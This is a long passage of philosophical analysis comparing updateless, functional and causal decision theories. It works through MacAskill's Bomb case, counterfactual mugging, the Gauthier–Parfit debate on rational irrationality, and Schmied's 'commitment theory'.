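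This gives UDT a respectable formal basis, but a critic can question whether the tree represents MacAskill's problem. Two nodes share an information set when the player can't tell which one she is at, but MacAskill's agent is certain that a real bomb is in front of her. cousin_it discusses a similar difficulty with counterfactual mugging, where the tree also needs a decision node for a simulated player. Some people accept such a node, while others feel it raises confusing questions about what it means to observe something.

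Uncertainty about being the simulation doesn't automatically favor Left. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a selfish agent who might be the simulation has no reason to care about the person outside, so she should still take Right. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that UDT cannot accommodate her preferences, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai (2023) lists this among the theory's unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, since humans do seem to have such preferences.

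### Avocado and hummus

MacAskill had seen Demski's standard before publishing and replied with an example in which an agent chooses between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Her prior was that she prefers avocado, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior, yet that she should obviously choose hummus.

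Demski answers that the prior is used to rank policies, and a policy may prescribe different sandwiches for different discoveries. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 70 percent probability to preferring avocado over hummus, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 6. Choosing avocado whatever she discovers has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Choosing whichever sandwich she discovers she prefers has an expected value of 10. So the better policy, judged by the prior, has her choose hummus if she discovers that she likes it better.

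That answers the example, which also shows where an updateless agent will differ from one that updates. What the agent would eat if she liked hummus doesn't affect how lunch goes if she likes avocado, so she can settle each case separately and get the same result as if she had updated. But in Bomb and the transparent boxes, what she would do after one observation affects what happens in the cases where she observes something else.

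### Counterfactual mugging

A defender of taking Left can add that an agent with that policy is very unlikely to see a bomb. Counterfactual mugging offers no similar reassurance, because the agent has a 50% chance of being asked to pay whatever its policy. This makes it the purest test of UDT. Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A completely honest predictor called Omega flips a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. After heads, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent it predicted would pay after tails. (Dai's version swaps heads and tails.) By the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing.

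Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay, but she hears of it only after the toss. She will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so she can't assume that another version of her is collecting the $10,000 in a parallel branch of the universe. Omega has made no mistake, and no policy would have made tails less likely. The only remaining reason to pay is what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

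One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offered a more realistic version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and comes to your house when only two tickets remain. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you repay him? Some readers said yes, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you may also want to repay him to maintain the friendship and to encourage people to do you such favors in the future. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him, as Omega would. So one can agree to repay Bob without agreeing to pay Omega.

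Another reader proposed a harder case, in which Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed differently, but now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. Some readers accepted even this. One objected that the agent is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega, and another called that a dodge because it leaves open what she should do if she is sane. Anyone who judges policies only by the prior seems bound to agree to the murders if the lost benefit was large enough and the story is credible.

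Defenders can also point to a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who pay always end up $9,900 richer, and agents who refuse get nothing. A follower of EDT who has updated on the coin also pays, because her paying now is good evidence that she would have paid had it landed the other way. The case therefore isn't the decisive argument for taking the other branch into account that it appears to be, since paying doesn't require an agent to give weight to winnings she knows she won't get.

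### Which prior the agent is bound to

The figure of $4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another post from 2009, notes that the agent got this probability from Omega, who told her the coin was fair. So her prior can't simply be whatever she believed before the encounter, when she had never heard of the game. To arrive at $4,950, she has to take account of Omega's existence and its rules while ignoring how the coin fell, and UDT's defenders need a reason for treating these facts differently.

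A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated the difficulty with a second honest being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

One commenter replied that No-mega can be ignored because Omega is the one who turned up. But another pointed out that an updateless agent isn't supposed to reason like that. If she uses the prior she had before she knew which of the two she would meet, it is unclear why she should keep using it now. If she uses what she knows now, she also knows that the coin landed tails, and paying only loses her $100.

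A defender answered that the agent's prior should give "I meet Omega" far more weight than "I meet Omega and No-mega is watching". Another being might equally well reward the people whom No-mega punishes, so the two would roughly cancel out. The answer is consistent, but it makes the decision depend on how probable the agent found strange predictors before she had met any. By UDT, an agent who started out expecting No-mega would be right to refuse.

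Demski's rule about constructions avoids the problem by taking the probabilities from the description of the case. This works well enough in Bomb, since MacAskill gives the error rate. But Demski also says that UDT does best according to the agent's own prior, which may differ from the probabilities in the description. Outside a thought experiment, no one stipulates the probabilities, so an agent has to use her own prior.

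An agent may also have reason not to be bound by her early beliefs. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if she simply wants to maximize expected value by a given prior. But an early prior may be badly wrong. In a game of chicken, for example, two agents can each be aggressive or give way. Each thinks the other will probably give way, and each commits to aggression before learning more, because an agent who waits and responds to what she learns can be exploited. They end up in the conflict that both wanted to avoid.

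### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a LessWrong post, considers a case where a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even. If the digit were odd, Omega would give her $10,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. Before she calculates the digit, she may reasonably give each possibility a probability of one half. Once she has worked out that it is even, an odd digit is a contradiction, whereas both outcomes of a coin toss were possible at one time.

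The post argues that she should pay anyway. Suppose an AI that cannot calculate the digit has to write a program that will face Omega in its place and will have enough computing power to find the answer. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. This is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all should take it. To act as it would have programmed a successor to act, the AI must keep a "logical prior" forever and go on paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling" and asks whether there is a way to escape it.

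Commenters on the post disagreed about the answer. One leaned towards refusing, arguing that in ordinary UDT an agent learns from an observation only where she is among a fixed collection of possible worlds. But she can learn from a calculation what those worlds are like, or whether some of them belong in the collection, so the calculation may change the value of her whole strategy. The commenter admitted having no general theory of how she should balance the two points of view.

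Another commenter would pay, but only after checking how Omega chose its question. If the agent can verify that Omega tossed a coin to decide whether to bet on odd or even, nobody can use the game to drain her of money, and she should pay however obvious the digit is. That answer is sensible, but it makes the case depend on a coin toss again.

A third commenter doubted that the problem is well defined. If the digit is in fact odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, although no sound verification could have shown this. One suggestion was that Omega should use whichever answer has the shorter proof from the supposition that the digit is even. This may fail when the digit is easy to calculate, because a short proof that it is odd makes it easy to derive anything from that supposition. The argument for paying also loses its basis in very simple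 cases, since an agent who could always see that 1 = 1 would never have agreed to bet against it.

DiGiovanni makes a related objection to updatelessness about logic. Appealing to an earlier perspective is most natural when an earlier self was uncertain and would have wanted to bind the later one, but for some logical facts no such self ever existed. The AI in the 2012 argument didn't know the answer when it wrote its program, but an agent who has always known a fact can't use that reasoning.

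Researchers have also tried to define a logical prior. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes one attempt, which gives each complete mathematical theory a "quality" equal to the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A fully consistent theory therefore has quality 1. The quality of a single statement is that of the highest-quality theory containing it. The attempt had difficulty with the next step, in which Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

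Ten years later, Dai still counted logical updatelessness among the open problems and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Dai thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of work as showing how puzzling decision theory is, rather than presenting FDT as a clear advance. One researcher replied that later work on learning agents had strengthened the case for UDT's recommendations, though not for any existing formal version of it. Dai remained sceptical because new problems had often appeared just when a solution looked close.

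## The middle view that the commitment is rational and the act is not

Some philosophers think that both sides are right, but about different questions. They hold that an agent can have good reason to become someone who would refuse a blackmailer or leave the $1,000 in the transparent box, and still act irrationally when she refuses or leaves the money. David Gauthier and Derek Parfit argued about this in the 1980s, long before FDT. They mostly discussed promises and threats, but the problem is similar, because other people treat the agent well or badly according to what they expect her to do.

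### Rational dispositions and the acts they lead to

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbor's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbor will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. But she is about to retire to Florida and will never see him again, so once he has helped her, helping him would only leave her worse off. If she always does what is best for her from the time of each choice onward, and cannot deceive him about this, he won't help and they will each harvest alone.

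Gauthier thinks such a farmer has misunderstood her reasons. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes her life go as well as possible, counting the benefits of the acts it allows. If she deliberates in a way that leads her to keep her word, she can sincerely assure her neighbor that she will help him, and he will help her first. Returning his help is then rational because it results from a rational way of deliberating, even though by then she would do better to leave.

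Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar who is very good at discerning intentions will pay an agent $1,000,000 at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day. By morning she either has the money or doesn't, so Kavka thinks drinking it would be irrational. Gauthier thinks she should drink it. If nothing else would convince the scholar, he argues, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth that released the toxin at eight. Making up her mind to drink it gets her the same million without the unpleasant night. But an agent strapped to a couch can't change her mind in the morning, and the comparison leaves out this difference, which matters to Kavka's side.

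Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, which draws on Thomas Schelling's work, a robber orders a man to hand over the gold in his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. Complying is also dangerous, since the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He holds that taking the drug was rational but denies that this makes the man's behavior under its influence rational.

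Gauthier replied that the crazy behavior was rational because it convinced the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's behavior now serves no purpose. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Since these acts still come from a disposition that benefits him, Gauthier's view implies that they are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

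Another of Parfit's examples is closer to Bomb. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other manages to become someone who ignores threats, since this is his only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that the second man should refuse, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition. Later he also required that acquiring the disposition had made the man's life go better. Parfit answers by supposing that the disposition had already saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised principle still implies that the man should refuse to give up the coconut, even though he will die.

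Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead say it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But the farmer could also rationally leave for Florida without helping her neighbor, because being trustworthy stops benefiting her once her crops are in. So the revised principle would not support the conclusion Gauthier wanted about promises.

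Gauthier had once defended the rationality of carrying out a nuclear threat after it had failed to deter an attack, but by 1994 he held that an agent should carry out a commitment only if this leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The farmer's assurance passes this test, but carrying out a failed threat normally doesn't. A general policy of making threats may pass, as when a firm always retaliates against competitors who cut prices and gains more from the policy than any one act of retaliation costs. No policy can justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever benefit her.

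Gauthier's later test would give the same verdict as FDT in some cases and the same verdict as its critics in others. Suppose an agent commits to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, and then sees a million dollars in the second transparent box. Leaving the $1,000 behind passes the test, because without the commitment she would almost certainly have found that box empty. Suppose instead that she commits to taking Left and then sees a bomb there. Taking Left fails the test, because without the commitment she would have paid $100 and lived.

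### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill ends *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a proposal that he thinks captures much of what is attractive about FDT. He would keep CDT but apply it to more than acts. Under "global" CDT, the right act, character, rule or decision procedure is the one with the best expected effects. The verdicts on these may differ. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He would say that the act is irrational but comes from a rational disposition.

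His example is the prisoner's dilemma. Take the payoffs from the twin case, but suppose that the other player is a stranger who judges people's characters correctly 90 percent of the time and cooperates only with those he takes to be cooperators. A cooperative character is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 to the agent. An uncooperative one is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So if she can shape her character before they meet, she should become a cooperator. But once the stranger has made up his mind, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever he has decided, so defecting is the right act. (MacAskill adds the assumption that the other player would use the money poorly, since otherwise an agent who cares about the world might want him to have it.)

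A cooperative character has this advantage only when it affects how others behave. MacAskill mentions repeated dilemmas, future opportunities that depend on the agent's record, and people who can tell what sort of person she is. None of these applies to a one-off dilemma against a psychological twin in another room. Her character doesn't cause her twin to have the same one, so global CDT gives her no reason to be a cooperator there. FDT's defenders would consider this a serious omission, because cooperation with a twin is one of their main examples.

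David Lewis held a similar view about nuclear deterrence. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, he accepts that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". He denies Gauthier's further claim that retaliation would be rational because it resulted from a rational intention.

### Binding

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz describes undergraduates who wanted to take one box but mostly did not reason like followers of EDT. Many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the predictor put in the million. Schwarz accepts this argument for an agent who knows about the problem before the prediction and can commit herself.

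Schwarz uses "committing" to mean what the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne called "binding" in 2004. An agent who binds herself to one-box turns her future self into something like an automaton. When the boxes arrive, she carries out the plan without weighing her options using what she then knows and wants. So Schwarz can say that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, although she could never rationally decide to one-box. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded from some puzzles involving infinity that ideally rational agents need this capacity, and Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic.

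Even if the man on the island cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, Parfit, by contrast, calls his refusal irrational, because only his own disposition stops him. There may also be a possibility between deciding afresh and acting like an automaton. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan even when it conflicts with her present preferences. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider.

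Agents in Newcomb's problem usually learn of it only after the prediction. For them, the corresponding idea is pre-emptive binding, in which an agent binds herself to one-box in any such problem before she has any reason to expect one. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses this. An agent could go further and bind herself to choose, in every situation, the way agents who do well in it are disposed to choose. But if she can do that blindly, she could presumably also do it deliberately, and then she is following a new decision theory. Schwarz counts FDT among such theories, along with Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and cohesive expected utility theory, which Christopher Meacham considered.

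Schwarz rejects the general argument for pre-emptive binding because it assumes that one-boxers do better overall. An agent who doesn't know which problems she will face can't assume this, since she might meet a demon who rewards people for being two-boxers.

### The commitment proposal of 2026

In July 2026, Schmied tried to make FDT's advice acceptable to people who find it absurd. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* begins with a blackmailer who demands $100 and would not have done so if he had predicted a refusal. Everyone agrees that an agent who could commit herself in advance to refusing should do so. Schmied then invites readers to make one general commitment: to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment" and leaves its exact scope to later research. On this account, the existing research by FDT's supporters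 is largely an attempt to work out what the commitment covers.

The proposal is meant to keep all of FDT's practical recommendations, but it gives up the claim that the acts themselves are rational. It is also meant to avoid suggesting that an agent changes the past or affects alternative realities. Decision theory would be the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory the study of how people should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied prefers this to global CDT partly because of counterfactual mugging. Someone who never anticipated that case may have no suitable disposition when it arises, and if she evaluates dispositions after learning how the coin fell, she will see no benefit in one that makes her pay. The great commitment would cover the case even if she had not anticipated it.

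Schmied's version of Bomb replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb in Right, which would take hours to clean up. The committed agent panics when she sees the live bomb. She works out what her past self would have chosen, weighing the cleaning against the tiny chance of burning to death, and concludes that she is committed to Left. She reaches for Right anyway but cannot take it, because she would feel she was betraying her past self. She takes Left and dies. Schmied compares this with telling oneself at night to get up early and then doing so without wanting to, but grants that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake.

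Several readers doubted that they could, or would want to. One would pay a few hundred dollars because a past self would have wanted it, but would not burn to death for that reason. "My past self is on his own," the reader wrote. Another said that their present self, who wasn't facing any boxes, would commit to not dying. That reader would have to accept the cleaning in nearly every case to avoid a tiny risk of death, which is a possible but extreme preference.

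Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written about FDT, took the middle view in a comment on Schmied's post. He thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act, that FDT correctly identifies the rational decision algorithm, and that Newcomb problems show the rational algorithm need not output the rational act. Schmied disagreed, because FDT's proponents claim that the act FDT recommends is correct, and Schmied thinks they are right. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series containing the proposal, Schmied treats commitment theory only as a starting point and says that the full view requires metaphysical claims.

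Dai argued that it makes no sense to say people should force their future selves to be irrational without first ruling out a more elegant account, on which they should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two aspects, one concerning decisions and the other commitments. That leaves the agent in front of the bomb with two conflicting standards and no instruction about which to follow.

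### Would followers of CDT and EDT replace their own theory?

Demski does not think separating acts from procedures answers the main argument for FDT. In comments on MacAskill's essay, he points out that followers of CDT and EDT who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory. Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. If the predictor is reliable, installing a one-boxing procedure on Monday will probably cause him to fill the opaque box, so by CDT's standards she should install it. A follower of FDT has no need to switch. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should lead to the best acts.

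He also argues that global CDT allows more than MacAskill admits, because it can evaluate the output of an algorithm on a given input. If an intervention on that output also affects a predictor running the same algorithm, then "Left" is the best output in Bomb, even by global CDT.

Parfit defends the middle view in his reply to Gauthier, using an argument he credits to Shelly Kagan. The argument concerns the theory that a rational act is whatever is best for the agent. Suppose people would benefit from believing a rival theory, so by the original theory they should believe it. If the original theory is true, the rival is still false, and if the original is false, its implications for what to believe don't matter. In the same way, CDT may be the correct account of rational acts even if its followers should adopt a different decision theory.

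Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however people form them, but he sees no reason to think that acts have a similar standard independent of the procedures that produce them. He thinks agents should prefer a theory they need not escape from, if one is available. This disagreement divides Demski from the middle view. Kagan's argument shows that CDT could be true even if its followers would replace it, but not that rational acts have the independent standard CDT is supposed to describe.

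The replacement argument also doesn't fully support FDT. In a comment on Schmied's post, Yudkowsky objected that a follower of CDT who makes a grand commitment ends up with "Son-of-CDT", a different theory. If a predictor examined her last week, no procedure she adopts today can affect his prediction, so she has a causal reason to adopt one-boxing only for predictions that her new procedure can still influence. This is compatible with Demski's claim, which concerns later problems. Schmied replied that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for the difference to matter to humans. That is plausible, but it doesn't help in Bomb, where the predictor is long dead. An agent who first considers the commitment after his death can't cause him to have left the box empty.

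### When nobody made a commitment

This leaves the agent who sees the bomb without having committed herself to anything. One commenter on MacAskill's essay observed that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before opening her eyes, to taking Left, so if she takes Right, she has merely failed to make a useful commitment. Another replied that she could accept this and still say that taking Right is rational for her because she made no such commitment. The second commenter didn't know how to answer her without showing that her selfish values were mistaken, and the first agreed that taking Right would then be rational.

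MacAskill and Schwarz would also tell her to take Right. She has no plan to carry out, and becoming a different sort of person now would not remove the bomb. Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but even if committing earlier would have been good, it doesn't follow that she should commit now, when the only effect would be her death.

A reader of Schmied's post suggested a way around this, based on Fisher's theory. The agent imagines an idealized past self at some "critical point", with only the information available then, and asks which disposition that self would have adopted. She can do this even if her actual past self never considered the problem or made a commitment. With an early enough critical point, this method would have her take Left in Bomb. But if it is supposed to settle what she ought to do now, the imaginary commitment plays the same role as the prior in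 UDT, and she again needs a reason to follow it when she knows that it will kill her.

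## How details of the prediction change the recommended act

MacAskill doesn't describe the prediction in Bomb in enough detail to settle what FDT recommends. Critics and defenders have mostly agreed that it tells the agent to take Left, but on some ways of filling in the details it recommends Right. Decision problems that involve predictors often have such gaps. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a correspondent agrees that these problems need fuller descriptions, and guesses that game theorists would then get the right answers with their usual methods.

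### What the simulation saw

MacAskill's predictor simulated the agent and planted a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulation saw a bomb in Left. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Dai works through both possibilities.

Suppose first that the simulation saw an empty box. It would have taken Left, which was free and harmless, so the predictor should have left the real box empty. If the real agent nevertheless finds a bomb there, the predictor must have made its one error in a trillion trillion. The agent's response to a bomb could not have influenced the prediction, because the simulation never faced one. UDT therefore recommends taking Right, as the critics do.

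If the simulation instead saw a bomb, the predictor was testing her response to a bomb. If her policy is to take Left, he almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the real box, so UDT recommends Left. MacAskill's objection depends on this second reading, but his text is compatible with the first.

Another commenter on the essay noticed a circularity. The predictor can't forecast what the agent will do until he knows what note she will read, but what he writes in the note depends on his forecast.

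### Four policies and two notes

Suppose the predictor always leaves an honest note. It reads "bomb" if he predicted Right and planted a bomb in Left, and "no bomb" if he predicted Left and planted nothing. The agent's policy must now cover both notes, so she has four options: always take Left, always take Right, obey the note by taking the box he predicted, or defy it by taking the other one.

The results depend on whether the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a "no bomb" note, her response to a "bomb" note, or what she will actually do after reading whichever note he leaves. The table ignores his rare errors.

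| Policy | Choice after "bomb" | Choice after "no bomb" | He forecasts her response to "no bomb" | He forecasts her response to "bomb" | He forecasts her actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Left | Left | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Always Right | Right | Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |
| Obey the note | Right | Left | Pays nothing | Pays $100 | Pays nothing or $100 |
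| Defy the note | Left | Right | Burns to death | Pays $100 | Burns to death or pays $100 |

On Dai's first reading, the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to "no bomb". Always taking Left and obeying the note would then be equally good if he never erred. But when he plants a bomb by mistake, an agent who always takes Left burns, while one who obeys the note pays $100, so obeying is the best policy. On Dai's second reading, he forecasts how the agent would respond to "bomb". Only an agent who always takes Left then avoids paying, so that policy is best unless she dreads burning to an extraordinary degree.

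In the last column, an agent who obeys the note makes either prediction come true, so her result depends on how the predictor picks between them. If he picks "no bomb" whenever it would come true, obeying costs her nothing and never kills her. UDT then recommends obeying, which includes taking Right if she ever sees a bomb.

But suppose the predictor picks "bomb" for one obedient agent in a million. Obeying then costs her a hundredth of a cent on average. If burning is as bad for her as losing $1 billion, always taking Left costs her an average of only a millionth of a billionth of a dollar, so UDT recommends always taking Left. MacAskill gives no rule for how the predictor picks. A reader of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asked why a follower of FDT wouldn't take Left unless she saw evidence of a bomb, which is the policy of obeying the note. If the predictor picks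 "bomb" for obedient agents even very rarely, that policy does worse than always taking Left, judged by the prior probabilities.

If an agent always does the opposite of what the note predicts, a predictor who leaves honest notes is wrong about her every time, so his error rate with her can't be one in a trillion trillion. Bomb is still possible, because that rate might describe his record with ordinary people, few of whom would take a box they believed held a bomb just to prove him wrong. But the rate can't hold for every policy the agent might consider, so a defender who uses it to compare policies has to specify which ones it covers.

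Schmied's version of Bomb avoids the problem in the same way as Drescher's rule for the transparent boxes, because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. An agent who would defy the note can no longer make his prediction wrong. He correctly foresees that she would take Left if she saw a bomb, so he leaves Left empty, and she then takes Right and spends hours cleaning up glitter unnecessarily. Schmied made the change because he found the original confusing and underspecified, and he credits a comment by Stuart Armstrong for this point. FDT clearly recommends Left in the revised case. The ambiguity therefore shows that MacAskill's derivation was incomplete, but it doesn't save FDT from the objection, because a critic can adopt Schmied's wording.

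*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what the note requires. It distinguishes a "straight" predictor, who forecasts what will happen without visibly changing the situation, from a "counterfactual" one, who forecasts what would have happened in a situation that may not be real. A straight predictor can't leave an informative note in Bomb, because he would have to write it before running the simulation that determines whether he plants a bomb. A counterfactual predictor can model the agent reading about a bomb, then leave both the note and a bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left.

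The post then recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack in which an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. He attacks only companies he predicts will pay, because attacking one that refuses takes effort and brings trouble with the police. According to the post, refusing is a good policy even though, in rare cases, a company that refuses loses its data. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog similarly compared Bomb to a case in which someone claims that a bomb in your house will go off unless you wire him $100.

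The ransomware version only gives the predictor a motive. FDT recommends the same act, so the objection still applies. Refusing does seem more natural in this version, but that may be partly because refusing to pay an extortionist usually discourages others, whereas MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction.

### Whether the note changes the problem

The disagreement about the note came up again in August 2025 under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post. The post objects to MacAskill's claim that a follower of FDT takes Left knowing that she will burn. If the simulation sees everything relevant that she sees, she can't tell whether she is the simulation.

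The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. She may take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, since nothing she can see depends on how it landed. But this comparison requires the second of Dai's readings and drops MacAskill's stipulation that the agent is certain of her situation.

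One commenter raised a different objection, that MacAskill worked out FDT's answer to a simpler problem without notes and then criticized the theory for giving that answer to the harder problem with them. A decision procedure is a function from the agent's information to an act. If nobody can leave a note, the agent has only two functions to choose from, one for each box. If she might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right, she has eight, because each function picks a box for each of the three cases.

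The commenter supported this with one of the eight functions, under which the agent takes Left if there is no note and defies any note she finds. Each honest note left for such an agent makes the prediction false, so to keep within his stated error rate, the predictor must leave her honest notes in fewer than one in a trillion trillion cases. The commenter then calculated the best policy on the assumption that notes are extremely rare. If notes are also honest enough, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and to obey any note, so FDT would recommend Right in the situation MacAskill describes. But if burning is as bad as losing $1 billion, and more than one note in ten million is a lie, the agent should take Right even after reading that Left is empty.

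This calculation supports Right only if the predictor is less reliable in the rare cases where he leaves a note. If he forecasts responses to notes as well as he forecasts everything else, an agent who would take Left after any note will still almost never find a bomb, while an obedient agent may have to pay. In MacAskill's case, the boxes are open and the agent can see the bomb with or without a note, so leaving notes rarely would not stop the agent from defying the predictor. The commenter shows that the stated error rate leaves a lot unsettled, but the case with rare notes differs from MacAskill's.

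The best reply in the exchange was that the note's meaning depends on what the predictor was forecasting. Suppose it means that the agent would take Right whatever notes she was shown. If her policy is different, the predictor has malfunctioned, and she should take Right to be safe. But suppose it means that she would take Right if told that there is a bomb in Left. Then she should take Left, because the prediction depends only on her response to that message, however many other notes she might have read.

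The first commenter answered that predictions about what she would do in other circumstances did not belong in the scenario under discussion. Another participant thought that a note predicting what she will do after reading it breaks the framework in which FDT works. If she can always do the opposite, the premise that the predictor is good is false, and we learn little about FDT from the case. The reply about the note's meaning seems right for Schmied's version, where the predictor predicts how she will respond to one particular sight. But the first commenter is right that MacAskill never specified this.

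### When the simulation knows less

A simulated agent might also be unable to tell which problem the simulation is for. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (July 2026) discusses a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent can take or leave $1,000, and a predictor gives her $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If a follower of FDT one-boxes in the ordinary problem, she can get only $1,000 in the Revenge. But if she knows that an apparent Newcomb's problem may be a simulation run for the Revenge, FDT can recommend taking both boxes in each problem, which gets her $1,001,000 in the Revenge.

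One reader objected that giving the simulation this information amounts to telling it that it is a simulation, which would make it useless for predicting the real agent. The reply was that neither the simulation nor the real agent learns which one she is. Both know only that they might be simulated, and have accurate probabilities for the situations they might be in. The reply also included an example with lower stakes in the ordinary problem, where one-boxing gains the agent about $1,000 but costs her $1 billion if a simulation of her is deciding a version of the Revenge. If she cares equally about the two problems, she should take both boxes in each. FDT's answer to a familiar problem can therefore depend on what else the agent's response might be used to decide.

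MacAskill's agent faces a milder form of this uncertainty because she doesn't know what the simulation saw. Judged by prior probabilities, even a small chance that it saw a bomb favors a policy of taking Left. The policy almost always saves her $100 if the simulation saw a bomb, and otherwise exposes her only to a very rare error.

Doubts about the predictor's reliability support Right instead. The commenter who counted eight functions noted that an agent who is unsure of the rules should nearly always take Right, because even a tiny chance of a bomb makes Left too dangerous. If burning is again as bad as losing $1 billion, always taking Right is better than always taking Left when there is more than a one in ten million chance that Left contains a bomb whatever her policy is. MacAskill's stipulations exclude such doubts, but readers may find the doubts hard to set aside when they imagine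 the bomb.

### Selfish agents who may be simulated

Even on the second reading, Dai thinks one version of MacAskill's objection succeeds against UDT. If the simulation also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one may be either the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about what happens to the one now looking at the box. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her to death and Right will cost her $100. She should therefore take Right, however likely she is to be the simulation.

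An agent who also cares about the person outside the simulation can have a reason to take Left. If her policy is to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb but the real agent almost never does, so whoever sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real person $100. If her policy is to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see bombs, and she could be either. The selfish agent can accept these probabilities and still have no reason to take Left, because the $100 would go to somebody else.

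UDT can't give the selfish agent's answer because its utility function assigns values to whole histories of the world. In one history, the simulation takes Left, the predictor leaves the real box empty, and the real person goes home with her $100. This history is the same whether the agent is the simulation or the real person, so UDT in effect forces her to be altruistic towards her copies.

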